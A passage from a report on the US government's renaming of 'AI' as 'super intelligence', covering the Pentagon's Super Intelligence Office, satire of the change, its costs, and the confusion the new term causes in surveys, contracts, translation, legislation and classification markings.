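Siegler reads the term as a "litmus test of fealty" to Trump. On this reading, executives who don't say "super intelligence" in interviews, blog posts and product launches may put their companies and shareholders at risk. Siegler's main example is Apple's Tim Cook, who had spent years building a good relationship with Trump. After Cook skipped a foreign trip that Trump wanted him to join, Trump soon said he had "a little problem" with him. Cook later presented Trump with a golden gift in the Oval Office, in front of the cameras.

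The example shows why executives might be careful, though it concerns a trip and not a word. The companies' private plans to save the new name for meetings with the government are better evidence, because they would have had little reason to do this if they had found the arguments for the name convincing. The loyalty reading explains some cases less well than others, since Bezos gave a reason that he may sincerely believe, and Zuckerberg had his own use for the word long before Trump did.

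Trump's allies have also corrected people who say "AI". When the podcast host Jason Calacanis mentioned his show *This Week in AI*, David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, corrected the title to "This Week in Super Intelligence". On 13 November a reporter asked Markwayne Mullin, the secretary of homeland security, whether an AI error might have grounded every flight in the country. "We call it 'SI' around here, remember," Mullin replied. Hendrix thought Mullin almost seemed to be joking.

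Later that month Trump rebuked the Fox News host Shannon Bream for saying "artificial intelligence" on air. He claimed that Paul Atkins, the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, would make the new term mandatory. EconoTimes notes that the commission oversees financial markets and that a different agency regulates broadcasting.

### A gift to AI's critics?

Pearl thinks opponents of the industry should welcome the name because it makes the AI business look "laughable and embarrassing", and he enjoys using it ironically. He found the first reactions on X overwhelmingly hostile, and some of the hostility came from the right. Natalie Winters, the White House correspondent for Steve Bannon's show *War Room*, said that "hammering" the term was "not what people voted for". Posts on X are a poor sample of public opinion, but Trump would normally expect Winters's audience to support him.

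The name may also help critics in a more serious way. Blazakis writes that "superintelligence" evokes doomsday for people who fear advanced AI. Many of them spent years trying to persuade the public that companies were working toward superintelligence. Now Musk has declared that "SpaceX is a super intelligence company", and anyone who looks the word up will soon find the warnings about it.

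## How was the office's new name received, and what did the satire mock?

The office's new name appears to have drawn much less comment than Trump's order. Most of the coverage came from publications that follow the military or government technology, and their reporters explained the name more than they attacked it. The strongest criticism in DefenseScoop was about the disappearance of most of the office's leaders from its website, rather than the name.

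### Coverage in the defense press

Defense reporters had noticed the problem with the term before the office adopted it. On 23 September, 51 days before the renaming, Croxton pointed out in Defense One that the term already had a technical meaning.

The Pentagon's announcement made the clash worse. In Newsroom America's version, the government is moving from "legacy artificial intelligence" to the era of super intelligence. In computing, a legacy system is an old one still in use. The phrase therefore suggests that AI is outdated and that super intelligence is its successor, although the September order defines them as the same thing. The announcement also describes the change as one of both terminology and "national security strategy", which goes further than the order's instructions to agencies.

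On 17 November, Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026) summarized the Pentagon's position as a change of name, not mission. That is fair for the programs, though the office did rewrite its mission statement. The article also explained that the order's new term covers the same systems as the old one, which implies that the office had no new kind of technology.

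Military AI also relayed a GovCIO report that four other departments (Treasury, Homeland Security, Veterans Affairs and State) had retitled their chief AI officers "chief SI officers". Unlike the Pentagon, these departments changed only the term "AI" in the title.

The experts mentioned in Terrill's Military Times article of 18 November called the term more aspirational than accurate. Better technology could one day make it accurate, at least for the most capable systems, but that wouldn't resolve Croxton's objection that the term already means something else, because the government would still be using it for spam filters.

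Vincent gave the clearest account of the older meaning in DefenseScoop's article of 24 November, describing superintelligence as still hypothetical. According to the article, the administration made the change because the new term would commit the government to developing the technology as fast as possible to counter American adversaries.

Vincent also counted job titles among the things that the order requires agencies to rename, though the IAPP's list leaves them out.

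Breaking Defense covered the Pentagon's reorganization in January, but it had no known article about the office's new name as of early December.

The critics of the office's new name are hard to identify. Terrill's summary does not name the experts, and the two people Vincent quotes from outside the government discuss openness, not terminology. Vincent explained the clash between the name and the older meaning of superintelligence without citing a specialist. The point hardly needed one, since the older meaning is easy to look up, but this coverage is poor evidence of how AI researchers as a group reacted to the name.

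The reporters kept writing "AI". Vincent's headline called the office "DOD's frontier AI organization", and Military AI called Stanley "the Pentagon's top AI official". The Military Times headline put "super intelligence" in quotation marks. The order doesn't bind these publications, and most of their readers probably wouldn't have known what a "top SI official" was.

### Who runs Maven?

Vincent's main subject was what the office had removed from its website. CDAO's old site, AI.mil, named nine leaders. By the week of 24 November, the leadership page of SI.mil listed only Stanley and his deputy, Andrew Mapes. These seven had gone:

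- Colonel Molly Solsbury, program director for Maven Smart System
- Liz Chirico, program director for the War Data Platform
- Davey Gibian, deputy for warfighting
- Rob Malpass, deputy for intelligence
- David Jin, acting deputy for the department's internal operations
- Kaleb Redden, deputy for policy
- Kaydee James, chief of staff

The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's old site also had a leadership page with biographies. Stanley's biography listed earlier work advising the head of US Southern Command on science and technology, and work for the Pentagon's organization against improvised bombs.

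According to Vincent, the redesign also removed basic details about the office's current priorities. AI.mil had briefly described each of the seven pace-setting projects. One of them, Open Arsenal, was supposed to turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours, not years". Another, Project Grant, was supposed to move deterrence from "static postures and speculation" to "dynamic pressure with interpretable results", a description few outsiders would have understood. But companies could at least learn from the site that these projects existed and ask about them.

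When DefenseScoop asked who was directing Maven, Pentagon spokespeople did not give a name. They would not confirm Solsbury's current job or describe the other senior positions, and they did not provide an up-to-date account of the office's structure. The organization chart linked in Vincent's article is from February 2025, before the office moved under the under secretary for research and engineering.

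An anonymous source told DefenseScoop that Solsbury no longer ran Maven, and suggested that several other senior posts were empty. DefenseScoop had reported the appointment of a new Maven director on 5 August. If that was Solsbury and the source is right, the Pentagon's best-known AI program lost its director in less than four months. This account comes from only one source, though, and the Pentagon neither confirmed nor denied it.

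Savan Kong, who was the Pentagon's first chief experience officer and now runs the AI startup Your Roster, said that reorganizing "is normal" and that a new team "gets to put its own mark on the mission". But Kong thought that "who runs a program like Maven isn't a minor detail". In Kong's view, being open about leadership during a transition builds trust, and removing the information "does the opposite".

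Kong and others told DefenseScoop that companies working with the office, Congress, and the troops who use its software need to know who is accountable for its tools. If an officer notices that Maven's vision models repeatedly label farm trucks as missile launchers, someone has to decide whether to correct the model, warn other units, or switch the feature off. Harper reported in September that Maven had more than 100,000 users, so such a decision could affect operations worldwide.

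A former US military official, whom Vincent does not name, said more broadly that "transparency is a must" because AI now has such a large part in planning and carrying out missions. Without it, the official warned, people might misuse or misapply the technology. Publishing a director's name would make it easier to know whom to question afterward, though it would not prevent misuse by itself.

The missing names probably matter less to members of Congress, who can demand a name from the Pentagon, and to Maven's users, who can presumably find out through their chain of command. A small company hoping to sell software to the office has fewer ways to learn whom to approach, and the public has fewer still, especially when the Pentagon will not answer reporters' questions.

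The shorter list of leaders may have an innocent explanation. The office had been changing its site in stages since the announcement, so the other leaders could reappear. If several posts really were empty, the list would be partly accurate. The Pentagon might also have become more cautious about naming people who run a system for choosing targets, although it had named Solsbury on the old site. None of these fully explains why Pentagon spokespeople would not say who was in charge of Maven. They may have been waiting to announce a successor, but they didn't tell DefenseScoop that.

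Kong's complaint is about the information the office removed from its website, not the words "super intelligence". The Pentagon could answer it by publishing a full list of leaders on SI.mil. The two issues came up together because the office redesigned its website when it changed its name.

### Duffel Blog's satire

Duffel Blog has published satire for a military audience since 2012. Its articles imitate news reports, usually with invented people and quotations. *Marine with extremely low IQ thrilled by switch to Super Intelligence* (Sharpe, 2026) mocked the Marine Corps for replacing "artificial intelligence" with the new term, and linked to a real Military.com report on the change.

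Duffel Blog published the article on 13 November, the same day the Pentagon renamed its office, but the timing was probably a coincidence. The article went up at 8 a.m. Eastern time, almost an hour and a half before Newsroom America reported the renaming. The satire mocks the Marine Corps' change of wording, not the Super Intelligence Office.

The satire's main character is a fictional infantryman, Lance Corporal Tyler Jenkins, who needed several waivers to enlist. He used to think "artificial intelligence" meant officers who had been to college. He now considers super intelligence the greatest technological advance since the cordless drill and admires how quickly the Marines have improved their computers. He says China has spent billions on making its machines smarter, while "all we had to do was put 'super' in front of ours".

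The joke is that only the name has changed. Sharpe describes a service-wide effort to replace every mention of the old term "despite the technology remaining exactly the same". According to a caption, the new system has the same capabilities as AI but "sounds significantly more lethal". Jenkins mistakenly thinks the new name refers to a new machine.

Much of the rest is about military bureaucracy. All of these details are Sharpe's inventions:

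- The Marines have to update 40,000 PowerPoint slides.
- A consulting firm gets $14.7 million to write a "Super Intelligence Implementation Roadmap".
- New office signs cost about $1,200 each, because an approved vendor has to make them and install them in secure facilities.
- The change takes about 18 months and needs a working group, which reports to a steering committee.

Sharpe also invents a compulsory online course to teach all Marines the difference between artificial intelligence and super intelligence. This may be the article's best joke, because there is no difference under the order's definition.

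A fictional spokesperson says that the Marines "cannot afford to fall behind China in the naming of emerging technologies". Trump had been describing super intelligence as a race with China, and the line makes it a race over names. The same spokesperson wants terminology to show the Corps' commitment to "lethality and technological superiority". Stanley used similar language when the Pentagon announced the office's new name later that morning, promising "decisive military superiority".

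The article is accurate about the main point but exaggerates the paperwork. The order exempts many existing documents, so most old slides could stay as they are. A Marine who reused one in a new briefing, though, would probably have to change it.

Sharpe mocks the idea that a grander word could improve a computer. Readers can enjoy the joke without knowing Bostrom's work or either definition of superintelligence, because "super" is also a boast in ordinary English.

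### What the renaming costs

No official figure for the cost of renaming the office was public by early December 2026. The announcement didn't give a price for the new logo and web address, or for the changes still to come.

The closest comparison is the much larger renaming of the Department of Defense itself. In September 2025, Trump ordered the Pentagon to use the name Department of War. Democrats in Congress, including Senator Jeff Merkley of Oregon, asked the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) to estimate the cost. CBO (2026) estimated that a modest renaming, mainly within the Office of the Secretary of Defense, would cost about $10 million. The estimate was uncertain because the Pentagon had not explained its plans.

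Most of the cost would be staff time. Fox News' *White House defends 'aptly named' Department of War* quotes CBO's examples: updating document templates, revising websites and changing letterhead. CBO calls these opportunity costs because the Pentagon would probably cover them from its existing budget by doing less of something else. If 200 employees each spent ten hours on new templates at $100 an hour, the work would cost $200,000. The Pentagon would not receive a bill for it, which may be one reason there is no cost figure for the office.

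A renaming costs more if it is done faster, applied to more of the department or carried out more completely, according to the passage of the estimate that Fortune (2026) quotes. KTVH, a Montana television station, reports CBO's example that replacing stationery, signs and nameplates all at once costs more than waiting until the old stock runs out or people change jobs.

| Renaming | Cost | Type of figure |
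|---|---|---|
| Department of War, minimal and gradual | At least a few million dollars | CBO estimate |
| Department of War, modest | About $10 million | CBO estimate |
| Department of War, broad and rapid | Up to $125 million | CBO estimate |
| Department of War, by act of Congress | Possibly hundreds of millions | CBO estimate |
| Five Pentagon bodies, over 30 days | $1.9 million | Reported spending |
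| Nine Army posts | At least $39 million | Army projection, 2023 |
| Super Intelligence Office | No public figure | – |

News reports often gave the range as $10 million to $125 million, as Army Times (2026) did. That leaves out the cheapest option, in which the Pentagon would phase in a minimal change for a few million dollars, and the most expensive, an act of Congress.

The $1.9 million is the only figure in the table for money the Pentagon had already spent. It covers what five bodies within the department spent as they adopted the Department of War name, and it comes from a report to Congress that Newser's *CBO* cites via CBS News. That averages $380,000 per body, though some may have spent far more than others. CBO warned that the total might be incomplete.

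Cost projections can also be too low. Fortune reports that the Army's $39 million for renaming nine posts, including Fort Bragg and Fort Hood, was nearly double an earlier estimate by the Naming Commission, which Congress had set up to replace Confederate names.

Renaming the Super Intelligence Office should cost much less than $10 million, since it is only one office. But the Pentagon changed the website, logo and social media accounts at once, which is the expensive way to do it, and planned to finish the rest within weeks. A total in the hundreds of thousands of dollars is a guess, though it would be consistent with the average for the five bodies. The consulting contract that Sharpe invented for the Marines would cost more than CBO's estimate for a modest renaming of the whole department.

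The cost of renaming the office is separate from the cost of changing "AI" to "SI" throughout the federal government, a change that affects far more people.

The office may have to pay for some of this work again if a later president restores the earlier names. Its full name is now the Department of War Super Intelligence Office, which combines two of Trump's new terms, and Congress has not written either into law. The office has already had to update its materials twice since September 2025, because the old AI.mil site had switched to "DoW" before the office took its new name.

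## What confusion can two meanings of one word cause?

So far, reporters and lawyers have mostly documented confusion about wording. Federal agencies use the old and new terms side by side, and companies must work out whether they mean the same thing. Worse errors, such as a foreign government mistaking office software for a superhuman machine, are only possibilities.

### Two terms on one page

Giella found officials "mostly compliant" with the September order, but both "AI" and "Super Intelligence" still appeared on the websites of some of the largest departments. The State Department calls Pax Silica, its initiative to secure the global supply chain for AI, a "flagship effort on Super Intelligence", then uses "AI" four times later on the same page. Similarly, half of the project names in the Energy Department's research awards contain "AI". Replacing the term in one of them, "AI-extended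 Interfacial Separations" (AXIS), would also mean changing the acronym.

White House staff were also still using the old term on 8 October, when Trump called people who kept it "the enemy", according to an Axios report that day cited in Raw Story's *Trump's rebrand escapade hits 'enemy' speedbump within the White House* (2026).

Some mixing of "AI" and "super intelligence" is unavoidable, because the order lets agencies leave older documents unchanged. But people normally assume that a writer who uses two terms means two things. Someone who had never heard of the order could read the Pax Silica page and conclude that super intelligence was an advanced technology and AI a more ordinary one.

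The White House has also applied the new term to earlier orders. SI.gov, whose home page is titled *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, counts Trump's orders "on Super Intelligence" across both of his terms. It lists his order of 23 July 2025 as "The American SI Stack", but the order's legal title still refers to exporting the "American AI Technology Stack". A student who searches the Federal Register for an "SI Stack" order will probably not find one.

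At least one technology executive has conflated the two meanings. Guy Zidkia, who heads mylo AI, told Giella that superintelligence "surpasses the best human minds across virtually every field", which is close to Bostrom's definition. He then said adopting the term "reflects recognition" of AI's progress toward more versatile systems. But the term the White House adopted also covers simple software.

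### A survey question

A new term can also distort statistics. The Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2026) describes a survey of about 1.2 million businesses that includes a question on whether they use AI. The businesses are in six groups of about 200,000, and a different group answers every two weeks, so each business reports every 12 weeks for a year.

On 19 October 2026 the U.S. Census Bureau changed its questions to ask about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)", and gave the September order as the reason. The software developer Simon Willison discovered this while updating a chart. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) compares the old and new questions.

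A company that uses a chatbot to draft advertisements might have answered yes in July and no in October, because nobody there thinks of the chatbot as "super". By October, about 40 percent of companies with at least 250 employees said they used AI, up from about 30 percent in February. If one in ten of those companies misread the new question and answered no, the figure would drop to 36 percent, canceling about three months of growth.

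An earlier change shows how much wording can matter. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked only about AI used in "producing goods or services", and about 12 percent of the largest companies said yes. Then it asked about "any of its business functions", and the share rose to about 30 percent within a few months. Some of the increase was real growth, but nobody can say how much, so Willison's new chart leaves a gap between the two series.

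The October change should do less damage, because it does not widen the question and it keeps the old name in parentheses. Examples such as "generative SI for marketing" sound silly, and Willison laughed at them, but most managers could work out what they mean. The examples also differ from those in the 2025 version, so any shift in the answers could come from the new name or the new examples. Sending the old wording to a random half of the businesses would have measured the effect directly. Willison mentions no such test and left the question of the effect open on 2 November, three days before the first answers to the new wording were due.

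The two meanings also make opinion polls on superintelligence hard to interpret. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI systems. These voters oppose a machine that does not exist if the word has its established meaning, but almost the whole software industry if it has the government's. Most of them probably had neither definition in mind.

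### Contracts and compliance

The day after Trump signed the order, Dickey predicted that organizations would see "SI" in federal documents while state laws, contracts, company policies and vendor questionnaires kept "AI". Compliance staff would then have to manage "two vocabularies" that might refer to the same systems in some settings but not others. Wiley Rein added that international industry standards might also diverge from federal usage. These were forecasts by lawyers, who are paid to advise on such problems, but a real case soon followed.

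Fannie Mae, a company that buys home loans from lenders, has been under federal control since 2008. Its *Information Security and Business Resiliency Supplement* sets security rules for its business partners, and the latest version has a new section on super intelligence. A notice at the top explains that "SI" replaces "AI" and that the "scope, meaning, and applicability of the requirements remain unchanged".

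The notice is clear about the word, but a hurried reader could wrongly conclude that the requirements have not changed. The new term does not alter them, but the other changes do. The section on super intelligence is new, and partners must comply fully with the updated rules by 18 January 2027.

Fannie Mae says it switched terms to follow "evolving industry terminology". That is an odd description, since some companies planned to use the new term only with the president and in federal work. Trump's order is the more likely cause, although it is addressed to executive departments and agencies and may not bind Fannie Mae.

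Lenders must also follow an earlier Fannie Mae document that uses the term "AI/ML", meaning artificial intelligence and machine learning, instead of "SI". Cooley's *Fannie Mae Issues AI/ML Governance Framework for Sellers and Servicers* identifies it as Lender Letter LL-2026-04, in effect since 6 August. The letter applies to lenders that use AI/ML to make or manage loans. According to a summary by another law firm, Orrick (2026), these lenders need written policies that fit their tolerance for risk and must review them at least once a year. The letter also requires them to follow the Supplement. A lender therefore has one set of duties to Fannie Mae for "AI/ML" and another for "SI".

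A program that learns from past loans to predict whether a borrower will repay is AI/ML under the letter and presumably super intelligence under the Supplement. A compliance officer who has read both documents can handle the difference with one line in a glossary.

The confusion is more likely to start with the lender's suppliers. The lender must hold service providers that handle Fannie Mae's confidential information to "substantially similar" security requirements, so it may well send them a questionnaire. If the form asks "Does your product use super intelligence?", a supplier who knows only the older meaning will answer no. The lender may then leave the product out of its controls, even though the rules cover it.

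A dispute could also reach a court. Lawyers often presume that different words in a contract have different meanings, so a supplier could argue that a clause on "SI" must cover something other than the "AI" in the next clause. Fannie Mae's notice includes a sentence that rules out this argument, but a supplier could still make it under a contract without one.

Companies that sell to both the federal government and California can't use just one term, because Governor Newsom's order keeps "artificial intelligence" in state documents "notwithstanding any rebranded or different terminology used by the federal government". The new name mostly means extra paperwork for them.

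### "The Pentagon will field super intelligence"

To "field" a system is to give it to troops to use. The sentence "the Pentagon will field super intelligence" could easily appear in a press release from the Super Intelligence Office, but different readers would understand it quite differently.

A contractor would want to know what to deliver. Any AI would do, even the program that predicts when trucks need new parts. An experienced bidder would ignore the name and read the performance requirements, such as how many breakdowns the program has to predict. If the call for bids was unclear, the bidder could ask the contracting officer. Under US contract law, bidders are expected to raise an obvious ambiguity before they bid.

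A small company new to defense work is more easily misled. It might assume that only OpenAI or Anthropic could supply "super intelligence" and decide not to bid, and the Pentagon would never find out. It might also worry that officials would ignore a proposal that offers "AI". Hendrix quotes a clause in which the executive branch "will not acknowledge" the older terms "in any applicable setting", which could be read literally to mean that. No sensible official would do this, especially while the governing statute uses the same word.

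A foreign defense ministry would want to know whether the sentence announced a new capability. It had early warning of the change in terms. After Trump's UN speech, a State Department official told American diplomats to use "SI" in "all remarks, positions and press elements". The next day Kratsios used it at a UN Security Council meeting on artificial intelligence and international security. An analyst who follows American politics would therefore read the sentence as "the Pentagon will field AI", which is not new.

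Translation makes the two meanings harder to tell apart. German writes compound nouns as one word, so the obvious translation of "super intelligence" is *Superintelligenz*, which is already the German word for what Bostrom described. In Chinese, too, the usual term for superintelligence is the literal translation of the government's term. A good translator would write "AI" and add a note, but only if they had heard of the order.

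An analyst who missed the note would find apparent confirmation on SI.gov, which opens with "America is in a race for Super Intelligence". Further down, the White House describes a science program that is already "using super intelligence". The two statements are consistent if the race is for the best systems, but a nervous reader could also conclude that the United States had something new and was about to arm itself with it. A false belief that one country had achieved superintelligence could destabilize international relations in some of the ways that Morris and colleagues feared from real superintelligence.

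A competent ministry probably wouldn't change its plans because of a single sentence. It would look at budgets, tests and data centers, and would probably ask its embassy in Washington. Ignoring a true claim may be the more serious mistake in the long run. If American officials spend years announcing "super intelligence" when they mean chatbots and maintenance software, other governments will learn to ignore the phrase, and they might still ignore it when it is literally true.

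Most AI safety researchers would recognize the Pentagon's vocabulary and guess that the sentence was about Maven or GenAI.mil. They would find the sentence alarming if it used the word in the established sense. Even Alexandr Wang of Meta, whose company is trying to build superintelligence, finds it hard to imagine people keeping control of one that is "1000x smarter" than they are.

The confusion is more likely to come later, when people search the archives. A historian in 2040 might want to know when American officials began to take superintelligence seriously. A search of federal documents would show a huge rise in uses of the word in the autumn of 2026, but nearly all of them would refer to ordinary software.

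### Would a ban on superintelligence cover "SI"?

In early December 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders declared AI a "national emergency" and, as Giella reports, called on Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Under the government's definition, a ban on super intelligence would outlaw spam filters, Maven and the chatbots on federal computers. Sanders doesn't mean that, but an opponent could claim in a campaign ad that he does.

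The bill that Sanders wrote with Representative Greg Casar should avoid this problem in court. Their summary defines "artificial superintelligence" by what a system can do, and a judge would apply that definition regardless of what an agency called the system. The 2025 petition against superintelligence also defines its term, so it has similar protection.

Any system the bill banned would almost certainly also be "super intelligence" in the government's sense, but very few of the systems that the government calls super intelligence would fall under the ban. An agency explaining the law to its staff might have to write that they may use super intelligence but not artificial superintelligence, which would be legally correct but would confuse many of them.

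The bill's low threshold matters more than the shared word. If a court found that GPT-6 Astra already met that threshold, the ban could reach commercial models like those the Super Intelligence Office offers to Pentagon staff, whatever the office was called. The outcome would depend on the bill's exact wording, not on a summary of it. For instance, if the bill covered models that match people at "most" tasks, rather than the summary's "broad range", it would probably ban fewer models.

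Congress could add to the confusion even without passing a ban. Representative Ted Lieu expects it to reserve "SI" for the most capable models. If it does, and the agencies follow Trump's broader usage, a committee could ask the Pentagon to name its "SI" systems, expecting two or three at most, and receive thousands of names.

### The abbreviation "SI"

In classified American documents, "SI" already stands for Special Intelligence, information obtained by intercepting foreign communications. The Pentagon's manual on marking classified information, DoD Manual 5200.01, Volume 2, includes it among the labels for especially sensitive intelligence. A report of this kind might have "TOP SECRET//SI//NOFORN" at the top and bottom of each page, where "NOFORN" means that foreign nationals may not see it. Reading such a report requires both a top secret clearance and specific access to SI material.

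The letters are hard to misread in that line because they have a fixed place between double slashes. They are easier to misread in conversation and email, where "Is this SI data?" could be about intercepted phone calls or about the examples used to train a computer-vision model. The Pentagon plans to bring commercial chatbots to its secret and top secret networks, so more people will work with both kinds of SI on the same screen.

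Somebody might lock away harmless training data because a colleague called it SI. That would be a nuisance, but an employee could also mistake a real SI warning for a technology label and forward intercepts to people who have no right to see them. Software that scans messages for classified material could also raise false alarms if it looked for the two letters without the slashes. It is unclear whether anyone has made such a mistake, and the public would probably not hear about one made on a classified network.

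Outside intelligence work, scientists use "SI" for the International System of Units, which includes the meter and the kilogram. The National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes guides to these units and is now adding "super intelligence" to its communications about AI. It is responsible for both subjects in the United States. People are unlikely to confuse the two meanings, but searching the institute's website for "SI" may become more tedious.

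### Do context, spelling and definitions prevent mistakes?

A defender of the new name could fairly reply that many English words have two meanings and people cope. The government writes "Super Intelligence" as two capitalized words, the technology industry usually writes "superintelligence" as one, and anyone who needs the legal definition can look it up.

Spelling is the weakest of these safeguards because the two forms sound the same, and Trump and his officials often use the term in speeches and interviews. Even publications that explain the difference don't always observe it. Giella points out that the industry writes the term as one word and Trump writes it as two, but the headline above her article refers to Trump's "superintelligence rebrand". The summary above Dickey's analysis describes agencies switching to "superintelligence", but Dickey's text uses "super intelligence".

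Context can show which meaning is intended. Someone reading a Pentagon notice about truck maintenance will not take "super intelligence" to mean a machine that outthinks humanity. Context helps least when a sentence is read on its own, as in a headline, a translation or a quotation found years later.

The risk of confusion in contracts and statutes seems modest because legal definitions work very well for people who look them up. Fannie Mae and the Census Bureau went further and put the explanation next to the term. Both explained "super intelligence" as meaning "artificial intelligence", which relies on readers knowing the name that Trump wants to retire.

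The definition may also change. If Congress defined "super intelligence" by a threshold of ability, documents written before and after the law would use the same term for different things, and a reader would have to check a document's date to know which meaning an agency intended.
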